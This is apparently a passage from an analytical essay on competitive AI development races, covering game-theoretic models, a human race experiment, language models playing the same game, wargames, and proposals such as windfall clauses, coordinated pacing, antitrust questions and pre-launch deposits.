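Two studies from 2026 use a game adapted from the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020). In that model, simulated companies copy whichever strategies have been earning the most. Two companies race for a prize, B. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

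When the prize B is so large and so near that other payoffs can be ignored, two safe companies get B/2 each. Two unsafe companies also split the prize, but they finish s times faster and lose it with probability p, so on average they earn s(1 − p) times as much per unit of time. Both companies are better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe company also takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe company averages B/4, while an unsafe one averages 3B/4 times s(1 − p). Safety therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

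With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these values, companies end up unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues think safety rules could do harm by delaying the benefits of AI, but they judge this by the racers' average payoff, which leaves out bystanders.

When the prize is far off, the companies' ordinary earnings matter more than winning. At a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe companies dominate if the prize is near and safe ones if it is distant. This fits the theory of enmity, because losing a distant prize is a small loss compared with a setback that wipes out years of earnings.

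### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned the model into a game for paid participants. The experimenters recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each participant played a company racing against a stranger's company for "technological supremacy".

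In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. They also earned a few points per round:

| Player's move | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

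Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser kept the points from each round.

Both players always played the same number of rounds, so the winner was simply whoever had made more unsafe moves.

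### The two equilibrium boundaries

Suppose each player must be either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. If p is the maximum risk, the expected points are:

| Player's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Against a safe rival, being safe is better when p is above 0.515, because 121.6(1 − p) is then less than 59. Against an unsafe rival, being safe is better only when p is above 0.921, because 68(1 − p) is then less than 5.4. So when p is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and when p is above 0.921, the only one is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, as in the example of the two coffee shops.

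The upper boundary is the tolerable risk, p*, from the earlier formula. An unsafe player who is beaten loses 62.6 of the 68 points a tie would bring, and one who suffers a setback loses all 68, so the game's equivalent of e is 62.6/68, or 0.921. A rival's setback does not hurt the loser, so q is 0 and p* equals e.

The 10% group was therefore below both boundaries, and the other two groups were between them. At 90%, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect only 6.8 each. Yet a player who is sure the rival will be unsafe still does slightly better by being unsafe too.

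These boundaries no longer hold if players can play safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Because players' choices often depended on their rival's previous move, the experimenters also analysed two strategies that copy that move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these included, playing safe whatever the rival does was never an equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other, so both play safe in every round.

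### What people chose

After the first round, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. The experimenters had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. Players' choices among gambles before the race did not predict how often they made unsafe moves.

The higher figure in the 10% group is hard to interpret because the experimenters added that group later and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups' figures was not statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

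Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. In one analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. This could mean that recklessness spreads between competitors, or that some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of a rival's unsafe move was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

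The result about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. How a player's position related to their next move depended on what both players had just done. The published estimates imply these changes in the odds of an unsafe move for each step a player was behind:

| Previous round | Change in odds per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
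| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

So players who were behind took more risks mainly after a round in which both had been safe. Even that result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance either.

The design may also have hidden part of the effect. A player could fall behind only by making fewer unsafe moves than the rival, so the players who were behind were probably more cautious to begin with. Randomly giving one player in each pair a head start would remove this problem. The experiment provides weak support for the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risks.

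### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven language models that played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

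The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. This table compares five of them with people and with the evolutionary model's prediction, as percentages of unsafe moves:

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
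| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The theory predicts that unsafe moves fall sharply between 60% and 90%, but none of these players showed a drop close to that. Claude Opus 5 was closer to the theory at the two extremes, where it made unsafe moves almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%.

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, but a weak predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People's play was also more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns and found all of them among people, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

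Instructions affected the models much more than risk attitudes affected people. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Anyone using such models to forecast an AI race could therefore get almost any answer by changing the description.

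Another set of descriptions comes close to varying enmity. The executive believes either that rival companies do better through mutual restraint or that each can gain only at the others' expense. The paper gives no results for these prompts.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven main ones. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The main models may have done better.

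Races with three to five players had the same problem as the human experiment, since a player's position could be a result of its unsafe moves as well as a cause of them. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking description, the pattern reversed, and it made them 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because unsafe moves put players in the lead, not because leading made them reckless.

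### Wargames about a Chinese breakthrough

Wargames use more realistic situations but give researchers less control. Girven, of RAND, describes two-hour exercises in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry respond to an imagined AI crisis. RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, when it published its first results.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The participants debate what to recommend to the president, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

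Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that building AGI first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

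This pattern is what we would expect if people weighed defeat against catastrophe, which is the assumption behind the ratio e. But participants already held these views before the exercise, and people who favoured confronting China may also be more inclined to believe that the first winner takes everything. Predd and colleagues could have tested this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that a lead would last and the other half that it would not. Participants also did not have to live with the consequences of their advice, and because they all advised the same president, the exercise could not show how two governments would respond to each other.

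### How to test enmity directly

In the race game, the payoffs for winning and losing were the same in every group. The experimenters varied only the risk, so neither the human nor the language-model results can show whether players would have been safer if losing had been less bad for them. The game also represents only very bitter rivalries, because e is above 0.9. A setback in the game harms only the player who caused it.

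Earlier experiments with tournaments come somewhat closer to testing the effect of enmity. According to the review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they have little chance of winning, though the effect depends on the contest's details. A winner-take-all prize makes losing worse, as higher enmity does, but the risks in these tournaments usually affect only a player's own result. The laboratory games of 1959 to 1962 suggested that some players would give up points to beat another player, but those games involved no risk of catastrophe.

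A direct test could be quite simple. Two players each choose once whether to rush or be careful. A player who rushes alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. The winner gets 100 points, but if the winner rushed, there is some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both players with nothing. The experimenter sets enmity by changing what the loser gets:

| Loser's points | Enmity (e) | Highest risk worth taking against a careful rival |
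|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 45% |

Each player would state the highest risk at which they would rush. The experimenter would then draw the actual risk at random, and the player would rush only if it was no higher than their stated limit. This would give players a reason to answer honestly. If the theory is right, the limits they state should rise with enmity, e.

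Paying losers more also raises players' average earnings, which might affect how they gamble. A fixed fee that players keep even after a catastrophe could even out average earnings without changing e.

The same test could separate the effect of spite from the effect of the money at stake. Some players would compete against a person and others, for the same payoffs, against a computer programmed to be careful. If people accepted a 35% risk to beat a person but only 25% to beat the computer, the difference would probably come from wanting another person to lose, since caution about gambling should affect both groups about equally.

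A further comparison would test Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision. Suppose e is 0.1, the risk is 20% and the rival is certain to rush. If a setback ruins only the winner, as in the existing race game, holding back guarantees 90 points and rushing is worth 85 on average, so a player should hold back. If a setback ruins both players, holding back is worth 72 and rushing 76, so a player should rush. The theory therefore predicts more rushing against a reckless rival when the harm is shared, even though each player is more likely to be ruined.

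## Ways to make losing less costly

The risk a competitor accepts depends on how bad losing would be, how reckless it expects its rival to be, and its private cost of rushing. Most proposals for calming the race would mainly change one of these factors. A competitor with e = 0.3 whose rival carries a 10% risk will tolerate a catastrophe risk of up to 37%. The table shows how much some example changes would lower that limit. A private cost of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference in value between a safe win and a catastrophe.

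| What changes | Proposals | Example | Tolerable risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 37% |
| Loss from a rival's win | Windfall clauses, merged projects, pledges to assist, knowledge-sharing pacts | e falls to 0.15 | 23.5% |
| Rival's expected recklessness | Verification, slowing down together | q falls to 5% | 33.5% |
| Private cost of rushing | Deposits that a reckless launcher forfeits | Rushing costs 0.1 | 27% |

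Halving enmity helps most here. But some ways to do this depend on the winner keeping its promises once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and money cannot make up for every kind of defeat.

### Windfall clauses

Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies agree in advance to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 race. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how much worse a company considers the donation than winning and keeping the money, on the same scale as e. At d = 0 the donation is just as good, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe. The clause lowers enmity from e to

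e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 over a laggard with e = 0.5 could keep a safety level of only 0.4. If both pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. If both pledge 65%, the leader can keep full safety. It then loses 0.13 in value by sharing the prize but avoids a 60% risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87.

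Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose two companies with e = 0.5 must decide before they know who is ahead. At μ = 2, they gain by pledging the whole prize as long as d is below 0.42. At μ = 1, where precautions have more effect on who wins, the limit rises to 0.56, so they would sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company gives anything up alone.

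In the model, companies would also usually still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want a smaller pledge. But once the leader has won safely, it has a reason to break its pledge, because it gains 0.13 by keeping everything. The paper acknowledges that a company with such profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

### How much the loser must get

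In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan gives part of the prize to the loser instead of to good causes. If the loser's share is S, a state gains by launching first when the prize is worth more than I/(s(1 − 2S)). Sharing also raises the winner's break-even point, because the winner keeps less. With a safety level of 0.8, an investment of 1 and D = 20, the thresholds are:

| Loser's share | Launch threshold | Winner's break-even |
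|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 10.4 |
| 44.4% | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 50% | None | 12.5 |

The critical share, at which the "suicide region" between the two thresholds disappears, is

S* = (1 − s)D/(I + 2(1 − s)D),

which is 4/9 here, or about 44%. At that share and a prize of 11.25, winner and loser do equally well and together break even, so launching is worthwhile for a state exactly when it is worthwhile for both states combined. With an equal split, going first brings only the investment cost, and each state would rather the other launched. Tan thinks a share somewhat above the critical one is a sensible buffer, since nobody knows D or s.

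A worse catastrophe raises the critical share only slightly, from 47% when D is 40 to 49.9% when D is 1,000, so an equal split would be enough however bad the catastrophe is.

Both states must also believe the promise. If they think there is a 50% chance that the winner would pay, the promised share has to be 89%. If they think the chance is below 44%, no promise is large enough. Tan expects the loser to lose its sovereignty, which would leave it no way to make the winner pay. A windfall clause is easiest to believe when the winner's lead is not decisive, but losing also does less harm in that case.

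Sharing wealth does little for a competitor that mainly fears the winner's values. Suppose the loser would also lose freedom it values at 2. That is more than 1.25, the loss from launching (1) divided by the chance that the launch succeeds (0.8), so each state would launch first even if wealth were split equally. In the earlier table of invented numbers, lost status and profit made up only 0.05 of the competitor's enmity of 0.30. Removing that 0.05 would lower the tolerable risk from 37% to 32.5%. To reduce the rest of the enmity, the winner would have to share power as well as money.

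### Merged projects and pledges to assist

Rivals that merge their projects can share power before anyone has won, with each partner having a say in how the AI behaves and who may use it. Merging also leaves fewer racers, which usually lowers the risk in the 2013 model.

Partners can still fall out once the technology works. Britain moved much of its atomic bomb research into the American project in 1943, but a law Congress passed in 1946 ended almost all sharing with Britain. OpenAI's founders also fought over control of the organisation, although they had created it partly to keep any one person from controlling AGI.

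OpenAI pledged in 2018 to stop competing with a trustworthy project close to AGI and to assist it, which puts the obligation on the loser instead of the winner. Its charter suggests that the pledge might typically apply once the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the laggard's enmity alone limits how careful the leader can be. A second-placed company that really stopped racing would therefore let the leader take more precautions, as long as no third company was close behind.

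OpenAI would have to keep its promise to help a rival that is ahead before anyone had won, so outsiders could see whether it did. But it would have to admit that it was losing, and it decides which projects deserve its help. The promise also covers only projects whose values OpenAI already accepts, so it would not have eased Musk's fear of DeepMind.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a pact in which a laggard gives up pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the pact resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

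Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is harder. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and start racing again. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard cannot catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying. The pact also does not need perfect monitoring.

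When the prize is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. President Trump gave the size of the American lead as his reason for not integrating AI efforts with China, which fits the second case.

The laggard does not have to trust the leader to share anything after winning, because the benefits arrive during the race. It must still accept that the leader will probably win, so a laggard that dreads the leader's values will agree only if it thinks it would probably lose anyway or if it values the knowledge highly.

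### Checking on rivals and slowing down together

Verifying that a rival is careful helps a little, but verifying that it has stopped could help much more, especially if a competitor has little to gain by winning and much to lose.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could control. It added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, who signed it, wrote that it helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could matter when each side would race if it expected the other to race, and hold back if it expected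 the other to hold back.

Amodei proposed a plan in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
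2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with evaluators by November. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace development. This went further than his June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for compulsory outside tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, as with aircraft.

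Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased systems can do. Evaluators embedded in the companies would see those systems and could fix this problem, but only if they were free to tell rivals or a regulator what they found.

Good information could also cause a rush at the end of the race. Tan warns that a competitor that is behind might launch an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is about to launch, and therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

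Verification and a joint slowdown do not depend on what the winner does later, so they do not make defeat less frightening. An evaluator can confirm that a rival tests its models properly, but not that its leaders would use a victory well.

### Support for pacing and objections to it

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's first essay the day it came out. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

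Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down.

The slowdown's effect on the order of the racers matters more for enmity than Amodei's motives do. He says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A plan that preserved everyone's position would suit Anthropic, but a laggard that strongly dislikes losing would have little reason to accept it.

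*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November essay was received coldly outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted more, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it.

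### The antitrust dispute

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when the other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, but the complaint also cites the employees' letter.

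The Sherman Act lawsuit relies on what the companies said in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawsuit quotes Amodei saying that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies also learn from public statements like these that their rivals might be willing to slow down.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Enmity discourages a company from slowing down alone, but companies might be able to restrain themselves without a formal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down without a binding contract because it can see what the other is doing. This works only if the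 danger is high enough, and a court might still treat the companies' public signals as evidence of a deal.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

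A broad antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law allows such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. However, sharing test methods is probably easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to develop AI, which the pacing proposals require.

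### Paying before launch

Ordinary liability makes a company pay after it has done harm. Amodei wants to keep it alongside new rules, and thinks obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. However, liability would not work after a catastrophe so large that nobody was left to sue or to pay.

Tan therefore suggests that a developer put up money before it launches, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if it launches without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Only the launcher bears this cost, so it does not cancel out of the decision as the shared catastrophe does.

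In Tan's formula, a deposit of P raises the launch threshold to (I + (1 − s)P)/s. A deposit of 2D prevents every launch that has a negative combined value for the two states, because it matches both states' losses. With the numbers above, 2D is 40, which raises the threshold from 1.25 to 11.25. A deposit of 10 would raise it to only 3.75.

Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks deposits would work best against disasters that people survive. But the rule may set the deposit higher than necessary. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time here, while under Tan's proposal it loses the deposit after any uncertified launch. If the developer was sure to lose the deposit by launching without a certificate, a deposit of 8 would deter it as much as 40 does in the formula. That is still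 eight times the cost of the investment, and the scheme depends on certifiers being able to recognise a dangerous system.

A deposit can restrain a competitor whatever its reason for wanting to win. If the loser would lose freedom it values at 2, the deposit in Tan's formula has to rise from 40 to 56. An independent custodian already holds the money, so nobody has to trust the winner to pay later. But Tan notes that a competitor expecting total dominance might be willing to forfeit the deposit, and it might also expect to be able to take the money back.

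A government could require deposits from the companies it regulates, but no one could force the United States or China to pay them. Both countries would have to agree to pay and find a custodian that neither could coerce.
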